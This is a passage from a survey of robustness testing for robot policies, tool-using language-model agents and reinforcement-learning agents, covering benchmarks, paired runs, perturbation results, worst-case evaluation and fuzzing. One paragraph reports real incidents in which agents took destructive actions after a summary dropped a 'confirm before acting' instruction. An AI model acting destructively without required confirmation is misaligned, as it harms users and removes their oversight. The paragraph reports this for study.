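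The third run helps explain this drop in success. When all three runs completed the affected instruction, average success on the next instruction was 85.5% in Base, 78.0% in Pre and 77.5% in Mid. The drop was about the same regardless of when the change happened, so most of it seems to come from continuing to work in a changed world. For example, a robot that closes a drawer despite a shifted camera must then lift a block with the camera still shifted.

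These comparisons leave out cases in which the change made the policy fail immediately, so they don't measure the full harm over a chain of instructions. But they do show that a test that stops after one instruction, as LIBERO-MAX does, misses part of that harm.

### Checking that the change caused the failure

Paired runs are useful only if they are identical before the change. A *null control* tests this by going through the whole procedure without changing anything. Pakdamansavoji made 293 such runs before the main evaluation. Of these, 283 reproduced Base exactly and 290 had the same result on every instruction, so the differences were too rare to explain losses of several points.

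Every run begins from a full reset and replays the recorded actions. Liu and colleagues load saved states in LIBERO to avoid replay errors. In CALVIN, however, a loaded state can be off by up to 1 centimetre because the saved observations leave out details such as an object's speed. An error that large could determine whether a gripper grasps a small block.

The scoring also needs checking, because CALVIN judges success by comparing the scene with how it looked at the start of the instruction. An evaluator who moves a block by 6 centimetres may complete a "push the block" task for the robot, or ruin a task that was going well. Pakdamansavoji corrects the reference scene for anything the evaluator moved. In an early version without the full correction, FLOWER appeared to lose 63 points when its arm was pushed while carrying a block, compared with 1 point after the correction.

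An evaluator must also make sure that the task is still possible after the change. One of the researchers reviewed 400 changed scenes from FLOWER's runs without knowing the outcomes, and judged 398 feasible and two unclear. This is good evidence that impossible tasks do not explain the losses, though it comes from one person and one policy's runs. The reviewer also saw both camera views, while UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT use only the fixed camera. Zhang, Jin and colleagues relied on automatic checks of support, visibility and collisions and have not finished their human audit, so the losses they report for moved objects could include some tasks that the move made impossible.

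The count includes cases in which no change took place, because dropping them would mean testing each policy on a different selection of cases. A weak policy that often fails early would then be judged only on the chains that suited it. Keeping these cases makes the overall scores comparable but pulls every loss towards zero.

The comparison between perceptual and physical changes leaves out cases where the change didn't take place. It took place in 73.6% of perceptual cases but only 52.1% of physical ones, often because the simulator found no room to move a block or insert an obstacle. The physical result therefore applies to scenes with enough free space.

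### Progress, time and sudden changes

The timing effect combines advantages and disadvantages for the robot. If a change arrives at step 150, the robot has already had 150 steps to make progress, and it spends less time with the spoiled image than it would have from the start, but it has only 210 steps left. A different step limit could change the timing effect even if the policy stayed the same.

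The strength of a change matters too. In a smaller exploratory test, Pakdamansavoji made the image noise four times as strong. Five policies recovered more than half of the loss when the noise came mid-motion, but four others recovered only 8% to 13%.

CALVIN-MAX and LIBERO-MAX each use one simulator, and their changes are sudden. A block is in one place in one image and several centimetres away in the next. In a real kitchen, the robot's camera would show a hand reaching in and the block sliding. Seeing the hand might help the robot anticipate the change, but the hand might also hide the block just when the robot needs to see it, so it isn't clear whether real changes would be easier or harder to handle.

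### Disturbing a real arm

In *Imagining Recovery*, published in August, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) disturbed a physical robot arm during tests. The arm ran a version of π0.5 trained on 100 human-controlled demonstrations of each skill, covering picking, placing and pushing household objects. Without disturbances, the arm completed 19 or 20 of 20 runs.

The next tests used five disturbances, with 20 runs each, spread over early, middle and late points in the run. The policy completed 6 of 20 runs when the instruction switched to a different object, 1 of 20 when the new instruction required a different skill, and 1 of 20 when the new goal conflicted with what the robot had already done. The other two disturbances were physical: a random jolt to all six joints, and a person moving every object on the table. The policy completed 9 of 20 runs under one of these and 4 of 20 under the other.

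These drops are far too large to be chance, even with 20 runs per condition. They are also much larger than in CALVIN-MAX, where pushing the arm by 5 or 10 centimetres caused an average loss of 4.2 points. The real-world disturbances were more drastic, so this difference is only weak evidence about whether simulators underestimate the problem. The study also had no runs that started with the objects in their new places, so it cannot separate the effect of the new positions from the effect of moving the objects during a run.

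Separate simulated tests in the same study found that the timing of a disturbance made a large difference for switched instructions but little for physical disturbances. CALVIN-MAX found a similar pattern. In a small exploratory test, its policies completed a revised instruction 9.4 points less often when it arrived mid-motion. The timing of physical changes had no detectable effect. However, the first study compared early disturbances with late ones, while CALVIN-MAX compared a change made mid-motion with the same change present from the start.

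Success rates also leave out what happens in a failed run. In 21 of the 100 disturbed runs on the real arm, the robot collided with something or an operator pressed the emergency stop. The two simulated benchmarks do not measure safety, so a policy that fails by stopping harmlessly gets the same score as one that fails by knocking over a glass.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested a recovery method that leaves the policy unchanged. The method monitors the policy's internal signals for unusual values. When it detects them, it computes how the policy would have continued from a recent familiar state, then moves the arm, and if necessary some of the objects, to match that continuation before returning control to the policy. With this method, the robot completed 17 to 19 of 20 runs under each disturbance. Evidently the policy could still do the task once it was returned to a state it could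 handle.

After the person had rearranged the table, the method usually carried the object named in the instruction back to where the policy's predicted continuation required it. This undid the part of the change that mattered most, which is different from coping with the changed scene. An arm cannot undo some other changes, such as polish on the floor.

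## Language-model agents when tools and surroundings change

A language-model agent can also end up in unfamiliar states, even if it works entirely in software. It reads files, queries databases and fills in forms by calling *tools*, programs that take a command with some arguments and return text. Evaluators test such agents by rewording requests, giving them false information, making tools fail and moving the things they are looking for. Results on how robust the agents are vary widely, mainly because the tests change different things.

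### What a state is for an agent that uses tools

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes tool use with the same loop of states, observations and actions used in robotics. The hidden state includes what the user really wants, how each tool actually works and whether each service is running. The agent sees only the request, a list of tools with their descriptions, and the results of its earlier calls. An action consists of a tool's name and its arguments.

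The state includes files, as with the terminal agents described earlier, and also database records and web pages. The conversation so far serves as the agent's memory. An evaluator who restarts a run halfway has to restore both the state and the conversation, because an agent with the same files but a different conversation can choose a different next action.

Suppose a language-model agent runs the mail room's software. To send a parcel, it looks up the recipient's door in a staff directory and then calls a booking tool. If the tool times out, the booking may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. The agent gets the same message either way, but calling the tool again creates a duplicate if the first booking went through. If the directory is a day out of date, the agent may book door 9 for someone who has moved to door 4, and every later step will use the wrong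 door. If a colleague has moved the address label to another folder, the agent's next command fails and it has to search for the label.

An observation can also go out of date after the agent has read it correctly. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) tests this with 40 question-answering tasks. The agent reads an altered document, the benchmark then restores the original, and the agent fails if it still relies on its first reading. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) leaves the environment unchanged but makes one observation stale or missing. It then uses paired runs to compare two remedies with simply carrying on. *Replanning* asks the agent to reconsider using what it already has, while a *refresh* queries the environment again, which is the only one of the two that could reveal door 4 in the mail room.

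### Rewording a request and breaking a tool

Zhou and colleagues built 22 kinds of perturbation from 199 tasks, basing most of the perturbations on problems developers had reported in real agent software. They tested 21 models, mostly small open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini. Each task requires a single correct tool call.

| Group | What changes | Typical loss of accuracy (points) |
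|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos, or a paraphrased request or description | Under 5 |
| Action | An extra tool, often with the same name as the right one | Mostly 10 to 20 |
| Reward | Near-identical tools that differ in cost or speed | About 40 |
| Transition | The first call returns an error | About 30 |

Paraphrases and typos did little harm, even to models that got only 52% of the unaltered tasks right, because rewording a request doesn't change the files or tools. An agent that understands the reworded request makes the same calls as before.

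The "reward" group is harder to interpret. It changes text that the agent reads, so Wibowo and colleagues would probably not classify it under the reward mechanism. It also changes the task. In several examples, the request gains a sentence such as "Please use a cost-effective option", and the agent must compare two tools where it previously had one obvious choice. Models often made a real mistake by choosing a tool whose name suggested a low cost although its description gave a higher one. But the largest losses in this group came from versions that abbreviate the right tool's name. In a published example, the expected answer changes from "mutation_type.find" to "mut_type.find", although the request mentions neither cost nor speed. It is unclear why a model should prefer the abbreviated tool, so some of the 40 points may come from the scoring.

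In the transition group, the benchmark intercepts the model's first call and returns an error, such as a timeout or a message that the service has received too many requests. The model then gets one more turn, and a correct call on that turn earns full credit. A small model called ToolRL failed 808 of these 1,194 trials. It made a wrong call in 53% of the failures and no call in the other 47%, where it often told the user to try again later.

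Larger models were not reliably better at handling the errors. LoopTool's accuracy on unaltered tasks rose from 71.4% with 8 billion parameters to 77.9% with 32 billion, but its accuracy after an error was 41.8% at the smaller size and 38.3% at the larger. Qwen3's accuracy after an error was 38.0% with 8 billion parameters and 37.7% with 32 billion. These results are weak evidence about today's strongest models, which are far more capable than any in the test.

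Training on other perturbations helped the small model somewhat with runtime errors. When Zhou and colleagues retrained it with altered requests and tool lists but no runtime errors, its failures after such errors fell from 808 to 702. The improvement came mainly from trying again more often, as it gave up in about 240 trials, down from 380. Its wrong calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 462.

Retrying is not always right, though. The benchmark gives full credit for a repeated call even when the error is due to invalid or expired credentials, which retrying would not fix. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates cases where the agent should retry, switch to an equivalent tool, or recognise that it has no way left to complete the task. Tool failures lowered performance in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points.

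### Tracing where a failed call begins

A wrong argument in a tool call can have several causes. Suppose someone renames the tools that a mail room agent uses, and the model calls the visitor log instead of the staff directory and gives it a date instead of a surname. The error is visible in the argument, but the model first went wrong when it picked the tool.

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) try to find that earlier point automatically. Their program checks whether the model made a call, used a valid format, chose the right tool and gave the correct arguments, and whether the final result was correct. If the visible error could have resulted from an earlier one, the program traces it to the earliest stage that could explain it.

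In the main experiment, seven models each produced 2,208 outputs from altered and unaltered versions of 48 basic tasks, for a total of 15,456 cases. The models succeeded in 97.9% of the unaltered cases. Their average success rate was 91.8% when the names or descriptions of tools changed, 77.3% when the user's request became vague, distracting or contradictory, and 68.8% when a tool timed out or gave unclear feedback. It was lowest, at 45.5%, when the tool's output was incomplete, corrupted or mixed with competing answers.

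That last figure includes some cases that may have no solution. Models succeeded in only 14.2% of cases with the hardest alteration, which removes evidence from the tool's output. A human annotator checked 20 mild and 20 severe cases, and judged the answer at least partly recoverable from the altered output in all of the mild ones but only 7 of the severe ones. Failure is therefore good evidence of a weakness in the mild cases, but often not in the severe ones.

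To check the tracing, Zheng and colleagues asked whether correcting the output at the traced stage would have rescued the task. It would have done so in 71 of 98 failures. In 48 of those 71, the model had made only one error, so correcting it was almost bound to work. The 28 failures with knock-on errors are better evidence, and the correction would have rescued 23 of them. It would have rescued none of the 22 failures with several independent errors.

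They also tested remedies on GPT-5.4 mini, using 30 tasks for each. When the request was unclear and they had traced the failures to the choice of tool, asking the model to reason step by step about the arguments left its success unchanged at 21 of 30. When the tools had unfamiliar names, printing familiar names beside them raised success from 21 to 30. The second remedy largely undoes the perturbation, so it confirms that the unfamiliar names were the problem but does not make the model more robust.

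The benchmark also combines changes from two groups. When both changes were of medium strength, average success was 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the more harmful change alone. Some extra loss is expected, since each change can cause its own failures. But the rough calculation used earlier for a moved camera and clutter, which assumes that neither change makes the other worse, predicts about 56%. For severe changes, it predicts 21.5%, close to the measured 20.0%. Only the medium-strength combinations therefore give evidence that two changes do more harm together than their separate effects imply.

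### Missing, extra and false information

All these tasks are short. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses longer ones, with 25 from APEX-Agents, which covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers workflows across realistic software applications.

Each perturbation alters one of four sources of information: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. It removes something the agent needs, adds something irrelevant or introduces an error. Four sources and three kinds of change give 12 families, and ten frontier models each attempted every task once per family. The tools keep working as before, so these changes affect later states only through the agent's actions, as a smear on the robot's lens does.

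| Model | APEX-Agents | Relative loss | Toolathlon | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
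| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both score 64.0 on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max loses nearly three times as many points after the changes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest score before the changes and only the seventh highest after them. Neither result could have been predicted from the unaltered scores alone.

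The Toolathlon losses are less certain because they depend on very few successes without alterations. GLM-5.2's score of 16.0 means it completed 4 of 25 tasks, with one attempt at each. If it had completed 3, its relative loss would be 40.8%, the same as Qwen3.8-Max's, instead of 55.6%.

The most harmful change also depends on the benchmark. Among the five models with detailed results, altered procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, and missing information in the request did by far the most on Toolathlon. The agent can get the missing information by asking a simulated user, so these cases partly test whether it asks.

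Some of the harm on APEX-Agents may come from how Xu and colleagues made the changes. The original tasks have no earlier conversation, so a language model invented one and then altered it. Altered procedures were also added to the request, as a rough plan. The unaltered tasks seem to have no such conversation or plan, so the comparison may combine the harm from an error in the plan with the effect of having a plan at all. Running the same tasks with a correct plan would separate the two.

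### What recovery costs and whether agents notice

An agent may still succeed after a change but need much more computation. Xu and colleagues measured this for Hunyuan-3-High in *tokens*, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Its successful runs used 73% more tokens on average after a change, and the number of successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median token count stayed almost the same, so a few very long runs account for the increase.

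Changes that produce no error message may be especially harmful. For the same model, giving a tool a false description lowered success by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. This may be because a tool with a false description still runs and gives no sign that anything is wrong. But there were only 19 false descriptions, so the 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four successes, compared with one for each of the other two changes.

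One failure on APEX-Agents shows how an agent can miss a gap in its information. The task was to calculate how much value a company adds by buying another. The buyer trades at 17.1 times earnings and pays 4.5 times earnings for a target that earns $466 million, so the answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The perturbation removed the 17.1 from the notes carried over from earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, multiplied them by 4.5 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

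Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after a change, though it had succeeded without the change. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it identified a problem and gave up. It never attributed the trouble to an altered input. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

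This evidence about how often agents notice problems is weaker than it appears, because the audit includes only failed runs. An agent that spotted the missing 17.1, looked it up and answered correctly would not be in the audit. Only ten of the 30 runs come from APEX-Agents, where this model's score fell by 41 points over 300 altered runs, so the audit may also miss much of what went wrong there. Comparing these failures with matched successful runs would show whether noticing a problem helps.

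### An object that moves during the task

The tests above change the agent's information or a tool's reply, but leave the object it is looking for in place. *MAP* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that moves the object somewhere else at a random step. The test uses ALFWorld, a household described in text, where an agent might have to find a mug, heat it and put it on a shelf.

The study compares three versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. The base version has no extra training. ACT-4B trained on about 2,000 recordings of experts carrying out tasks. MAP-4B trained on about 2,000 recordings in which a stronger model first explored the surroundings, wrote down where things were and what could be done with them, and then acted.

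| Model | Success, nothing moved | Success, object moved | Re-exploration rate | Steps after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 58.5% | 45.6% | 62.8% | 11.2 |
| ACT-4B | 78.2% | 64.8% | 69.0% | 13.0 |
| MAP-4B | 87.1% | 79.5% | 80.9% | 7.3 |

MAP-4B lost 7.6 points, ACT-4B lost 13.4 and the base model lost 12.9. Training on recordings of exploration therefore seems to help more than training on recordings of finished work, but ALFWorld has only 134 test games, so the gap between the two trained models is about eight games.

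The unmoved scores match those that these models get without a separate exploration phase. With that phase, MAP-4B reaches 94.1%. The test therefore seems to measure habits the model learned in training. It doesn't show how an agent that has just made a map would perform once the map goes out of date. Such an agent might do worse if it trusted the map too much.

The other two measures are less informative than their names suggest. The *re-exploration rate* is the share of runs in which the agent goes to at least one other location after the move. An agent that was about to visit another room anyway would count as re-exploring, even if it hadn't noticed the move. The other measure, the number of steps after the move, counts every step until the run ends, including those the agent would have needed if nothing had moved, and it includes failed runs. A model that is quicker at household tasks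 would therefore score better even if it recovered no faster. Subtracting the steps left in a paired run with no move would come closer to measuring recovery time.

When the rules change, the agent has to learn the new ones as well as search again. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) hides what its tools do and then changes their behaviour during a session. Agents tended either to keep their old beliefs or to try everything in turn, even when they could have inferred the next step from what they had already worked out.

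### Does capability bring robustness?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust on a task once they master it, so researchers may need to spend less effort measuring robustness separately. If so, much of the testing in this field would be needed only temporarily.

Nine models answered 100 questions from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging the tone of film reviews to graduate-level science. Each question came in 24 versions, which differed in wording, worked examples, stray characters or the randomness of the model's output. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

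Some of this link is unavoidable, because a model that is always right also always gives the same answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the results with chance. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each version, independently of the others, would get all 24 versions right on only 48% of questions (0.97²⁴). On the film reviews, models scored 95% to 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions, far above chance. The models' mistakes evidently cluster on particular questions instead of appearing at random when the wording changes.

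The agent benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent changes what it does after a problem such as a timeout or a missing figure. It must then do something new, such as calling again, checking another source or asking the user. This differs from the 24 versions, where the meaning and the right answer stay the same. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that their conclusions may not extend to tool use or to changes that alter the meaning.

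Where the two kinds of test overlap, their results largely agree. Typos and paraphrases lowered every model's score in *AgentRobustBench* by less than 5 points, and the models in *ToolRobustBench* still succeeded in about 93% of cases when tools had new names or vaguer descriptions. The agreement is only approximate, because average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, and a test of whether 24 answers are identical would detect those changes.

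*ToolRobustBench* also provides the clearest counterexample to a broader version of the claim, since mastering tasks in clean conditions did not make its models able to deal with bad tool output. Their average success fell from 97.9% on the unaltered tasks to 49.1% under the severe changes. Some of the severe cases may have been unsolvable, but success was only 86.9% even under the mildest changes.

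The 92.4% comes largely from comparing easy datasets with hard ones, whereas Xu and colleagues compare models on the same tasks. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' data show similar contrasts between models. For example, on a set of yes-or-no questions, two versions of gpt-oss scored within one point of each other, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

More capable models may still be more robust on average. In *AgentPerturb*, the three models with the highest scores on a general capability index lost less than half as much as the other seven, but with only ten models, the overall link between capability and robustness was not statistically significant. One of the three, Kimi-K3, lost 2.5% on APEX-Agents, where its score in the unaltered environment, 40.0, was the lowest of any model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, yet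 they lost 4.4% and 46.6%, respectively.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that robustness generally improves with model size but that consistency often gets worse. Over 24 months of model development, overall reliability improved only slightly. It is therefore reasonable to guess that a more capable model will be more robust to rewording, but an operator who expects tools to fail needs to test directly how the agent handles those failures.

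### What agent safety benchmarks cover

These benchmarks measure whether the agent finishes its task. They do not show whether it still behaves safely after a change, for example whether an agent that normally asks before deleting files still asks after two timeouts. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. None focuses mainly on robustness and seven cover it in part, while nine focus on risks from several agents interacting and seven on attacks through an agent's memory or stored data.

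Besides coping with a changed environment, "robustness" in the review covers acting on invented information, errors that spread through a plan, and inconsistent behaviour when someone rephrases a request. The review also excludes benchmarks that measure only task performance, and its search ended before *AgentRobustBench*, *ToolRobustBench* and *AgentPerturb* appeared. The zero therefore means that the reviewers found no benchmark built mainly to test whether safe behaviour survives change, not that nobody tests agents under change.

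One untested change happens in ordinary use, when a conversation becomes too long for a model to process and the software around the agent, as it often does, replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent continues without it, even though the files, the tools and the user's wishes haven't changed. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after losing instructions this way. They found no benchmark that tests for this problem.

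## Searching for the changes that do most harm

In most of the tests so far, an evaluator chose the changes in advance. A policy can pass all of these tests and still fail under a change that nobody thought to include. Even small details of a change can matter, as the two versions of Freeway with stopped cars showed. An evaluator can instead define a range of allowed changes and have a program search it for harmful ones.

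### Why ordinary testing misses rare failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed how easily random testing can miss failures, even when the environment doesn't change. To be confident that a policy fails at a rate below ε, an evaluator needs at least 1/ε random test runs. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 runs. An evaluator who tried 10,000 random starting poses would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls. The evaluator would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, more than the 300,000 the agent had trained on.

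The search used records from training, when earlier versions of the agent fell more often. A network trained on these records predicted how likely the agent was to fall from each starting pose. The program then drew many poses, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The search took a median of 33 runs, and on a driving task it took 5 runs instead of 1,000.

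Searches for harmful changes mostly follow the same steps:

1. Define the allowed changes, such as any floor friction between two limits.
2. Propose one of them.
3. Run the policy and record its return and any failure.
4. Keep the changes that lowered the return or caused a failure, and use them to choose the next proposal.
5. Repeat until time runs out.

### The worst case and the average

The set of transition rules that the evaluator allows is called an *uncertainty set*. If J(π, p) is the expected return of policy π under transition rule p, the policy's worst-case return over the uncertainty set 𝒫 is

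J_worst(π) = min J(π, p), over all p in 𝒫

Suppose the delivery robot may face any of ten floors, from dull to very slippery. On nine of them, a fast policy delivers the parcel in 10 steps and earns 10 − 1 = 9 points. On the slipperiest floor, the robot hits a wall after 10 steps under that policy and earns −5 − 1 = −6. A slow policy delivers the parcel in 30 steps on every floor and earns 10 − 3 = 7.

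| Policy | Average over ten floors | Worst floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 7.5 | −6 |
| Slow | 7.0 | 7 |

The fast policy has the better average, which doesn't show that it crashes on one floor. An evaluator who tested three of the ten floors at random would miss that floor 70% of the time.

Judging policies by their worst case has a weakness too, because it ignores how likely each floor is. If the slipperiest floor occurs on a share x of days, the fast policy earns 9 − 15x on average, which is more than 7 as long as x is below about 13%. The worst case is the better guide when a single crash is unacceptable or when nobody can estimate x.

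In this example, the floor stays the same for the whole run. In a harsher version, an opponent picks a rule from the set at every step, after seeing the state and the robot's action. The worst-case return is then the same or lower, since the opponent could still pick the same rule every time.

### A grid of masses and frictions

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test of worst-case performance. It has six simulated control tasks, most using bodies from earlier benchmarks, and varies up to three physical properties in each. For the two-legged Walker, friction ranges from 0.1 to 4.0 (normally 0.7), torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 (normally 3.53) and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6.0 (normally 3.93).

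The test places an evenly spaced grid over these ranges, runs the policy several times at each point, and reports the average and the lowest score. The table shows results for four training methods, each averaged over ten training runs. TD3 trains only with the normal values. RARL trains against a second agent that learns to push the body. Domain randomization draws new values from the ranges for each episode, and M2TD3 trains for the worst values in those ranges.

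| Method | Ant, average | Ant, worst | Walker, average | Walker, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2,600 | −124 | 2,965 | 114 |
| RARL | 4,651 | 960 | 2,493 | 360 |
| Domain randomization | 7,501 | 20 | 4,611 | 1,318 |
| M2TD3 | 5,577 | 2,323 | 4,311 | 2,214 |

On the four-legged Ant, domain randomization has by far the highest average score, but its worst-case score is close to zero. M2TD3 has a much better worst-case score and an average about a quarter lower. On Walker, M2TD3's worst-case lead is less certain because its ten training runs varied widely (a standard deviation of 1,330 points). RARL has a better worst-case score than TD3 on Walker but a lower average, so training against an opponent can make a policy worse in most conditions.

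These "worst" scores are the lowest on the grid, but the true minimum could lie between two grid points. The grid also becomes too large to test in full as the number of properties grows. With ten values per property, three properties give 1,000 environments and 15 give a million billion. With more than a few properties, an evaluator has to choose which changes to try.

### Following the agent's own predictions

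One way to choose is to use the policy's own prediction of its return. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this with agents trained by PPO, which also trains a *critic*, a network V(x) that predicts the return from an observation x. They calculated the direction in which this prediction falls fastest and took a step of size ε that way:

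x′ = x − ε ∇V(x) / ‖∇V(x)‖

They then changed the simulator to match x′. In a motorway simulator, this moved the other cars and altered their speeds, so the agent faced a road that was actually more dangerous rather than one that only appeared so.

For small ε, these changes did more harm than those of an adversary trained to do harm. For large ε, the trained adversary did more harm, but the disturbances became much less realistic. Some agents practised against the critic-based changes in light traffic and were then tested in traffic twice as dense. They did at least as well there as agents trained in the dense traffic. However, this result depended heavily on ε, and Schott and colleagues seem to have picked the best value using scores from the dense traffic, which a developer preparing for an unknown environment would not have.

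The method also relies on the critic being right about unfamiliar states. The Amidar agent's predictions were least accurate in those states, so a similar critic could steer the search away from the most harmful changes.

### Onions on the counter

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied changes that a person could make by hand before a run. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. One policy controlled both cooks. An attacker could make up to three changes, each of which put an onion or a dish on an empty counter within reach, or put onions in an empty pot. The cooks could have produced any of these kitchens themselves from the normal start.

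Playing full games in every possible kitchen would take too long, so Wang and Liu estimate the harm from recordings of the policy in the normal kitchen. Let a* be the action that the policy prefers at a recorded step with state s, and let Δ be the difference that a new object makes to the policy's input. The estimated harm is

−Σ ∇π(a* | s) · Δ, summed over the recorded steps

where the gradient ∇π measures how the probability of a* responds to small changes in the input. The score is high if the object would make the policy less likely to do what it normally does. Wang and Liu discard changes that often occur in the recordings, since the policy is used to them, score every remaining object separately and combine the highest-scoring ones.

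Their defence, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), has two stages. An agent that earns nothing in an altered kitchen has no reward to learn from, so BAT first trains it to act there roughly as it would in the normal kitchen. BAT then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning from a mixture of normal, randomly altered and deliberately altered starts. The table compares agents trained with BAT with agents that had the same amount of extra training in the normal kitchen. Each cell gives the scores with no change, with random changes and with deliberately chosen changes.

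| Kitchen layout | Extra ordinary training | BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 342 → 88 → 37 | 373 → 270 → 197 |
| Cross | 400 → 36 → 5 | 460 → 279 → 196 |
| Double Counters | 305 → 30 → 9 | 353 → 181 → 99 |
| Matrix | 321 → 47 → 11 | 336 → 209 → 108 |

Random changes alone lowered the ordinary agents' scores by 74% to 91%, so an evaluator hardly needed a search to see that they were fragile. The search is more informative for the BAT agents. On Matrix, random changes lowered their scores by 38%, while changes chosen by the search lowered them by 68%. The search may not have found the worst possible changes, and the scores are averages over ten altered kitchens, so the lowest individual scores could be well below these averages.

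Much of BAT's benefit probably comes from practising in varied kitchens. Agents that simply trained from the same mixture of starts scored 221 under attack on Coordination Ring, more than BAT's 197, but only 91 on Cross. Wang and Liu have tested the attack and the defence only in this two-dimensional game.

### Fuzz testing

Software engineers have long used *fuzzing*, which feeds a program large numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applies fuzzing to trained policies, altering the starting state to find serious failures such as collisions or falls.

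MDPFuzz keeps a pool of starting states. It measures how sensitive the policy is to each one by making a small random change and dividing the resulting difference in return by the size of the change. It then picks a state from the pool, favouring sensitive ones, alters it and runs the policy from there. If the policy crashes, MDPFuzz records the altered state as a failure. Otherwise it adds the altered state to the pool if the return was lower than before, or if the run passed through an unusual sequence of states.

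The fuzzer measures returns and crashes because an odd action often does no harm. Pang and colleagues forced a simulated car to steer hard left or right in one of the 100 frames of a run, and it never crashed in 1,000 runs. With half the frames altered, it crashed in only 11.5% of runs. This is a reason for caution about Wang and Liu's estimate, which is based on changed actions, although they do confirm the harm by playing the games.

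In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found an average of 81 to 162 crashes for each of five policies. Pang and colleagues credited much of this to the preference for unusual sequences, but Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, the pool contained the final states of runs instead of their starting states. In a new implementation, the version without the preference always found at least as many failures as the version with it, and both beat random testing on six of seven tasks.

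*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares an updated MDPFuzz with four other fuzzers and random testing. The table gives some of the results on BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground and the search varies the terrain. Each method had 12 hours. The last column counts groups of similar crashes.

| Method | Tests run | Crashes | Crashes per 100 tests | Kinds of crash |
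|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 13.0 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 16.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but random testing found slightly more kinds of crash. The difference in kinds was larger on a driving simulator, where MDPFuzz found 291 crashes of 2 kinds and random testing found 157 crashes of about 6 kinds. The number of crashes is therefore a poor measure of how many different faults a search has found.

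Developers can also train a policy on the crashes a fuzzer finds, but they should not judge the result with the same fuzzer. Pang and colleagues retrained an aircraft collision-avoidance system this way, and MDPFuzz then found 29 crashes instead of 139. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on QDFuzz's crashes. QDFuzz then found 42% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 31% more and random testing found 15% more. By contrast, training on the few crashes from SeqDivFuzz reduced the number of crashes that each of the six methods found, by between 2% and 80%.

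### Impossible and hopeless states

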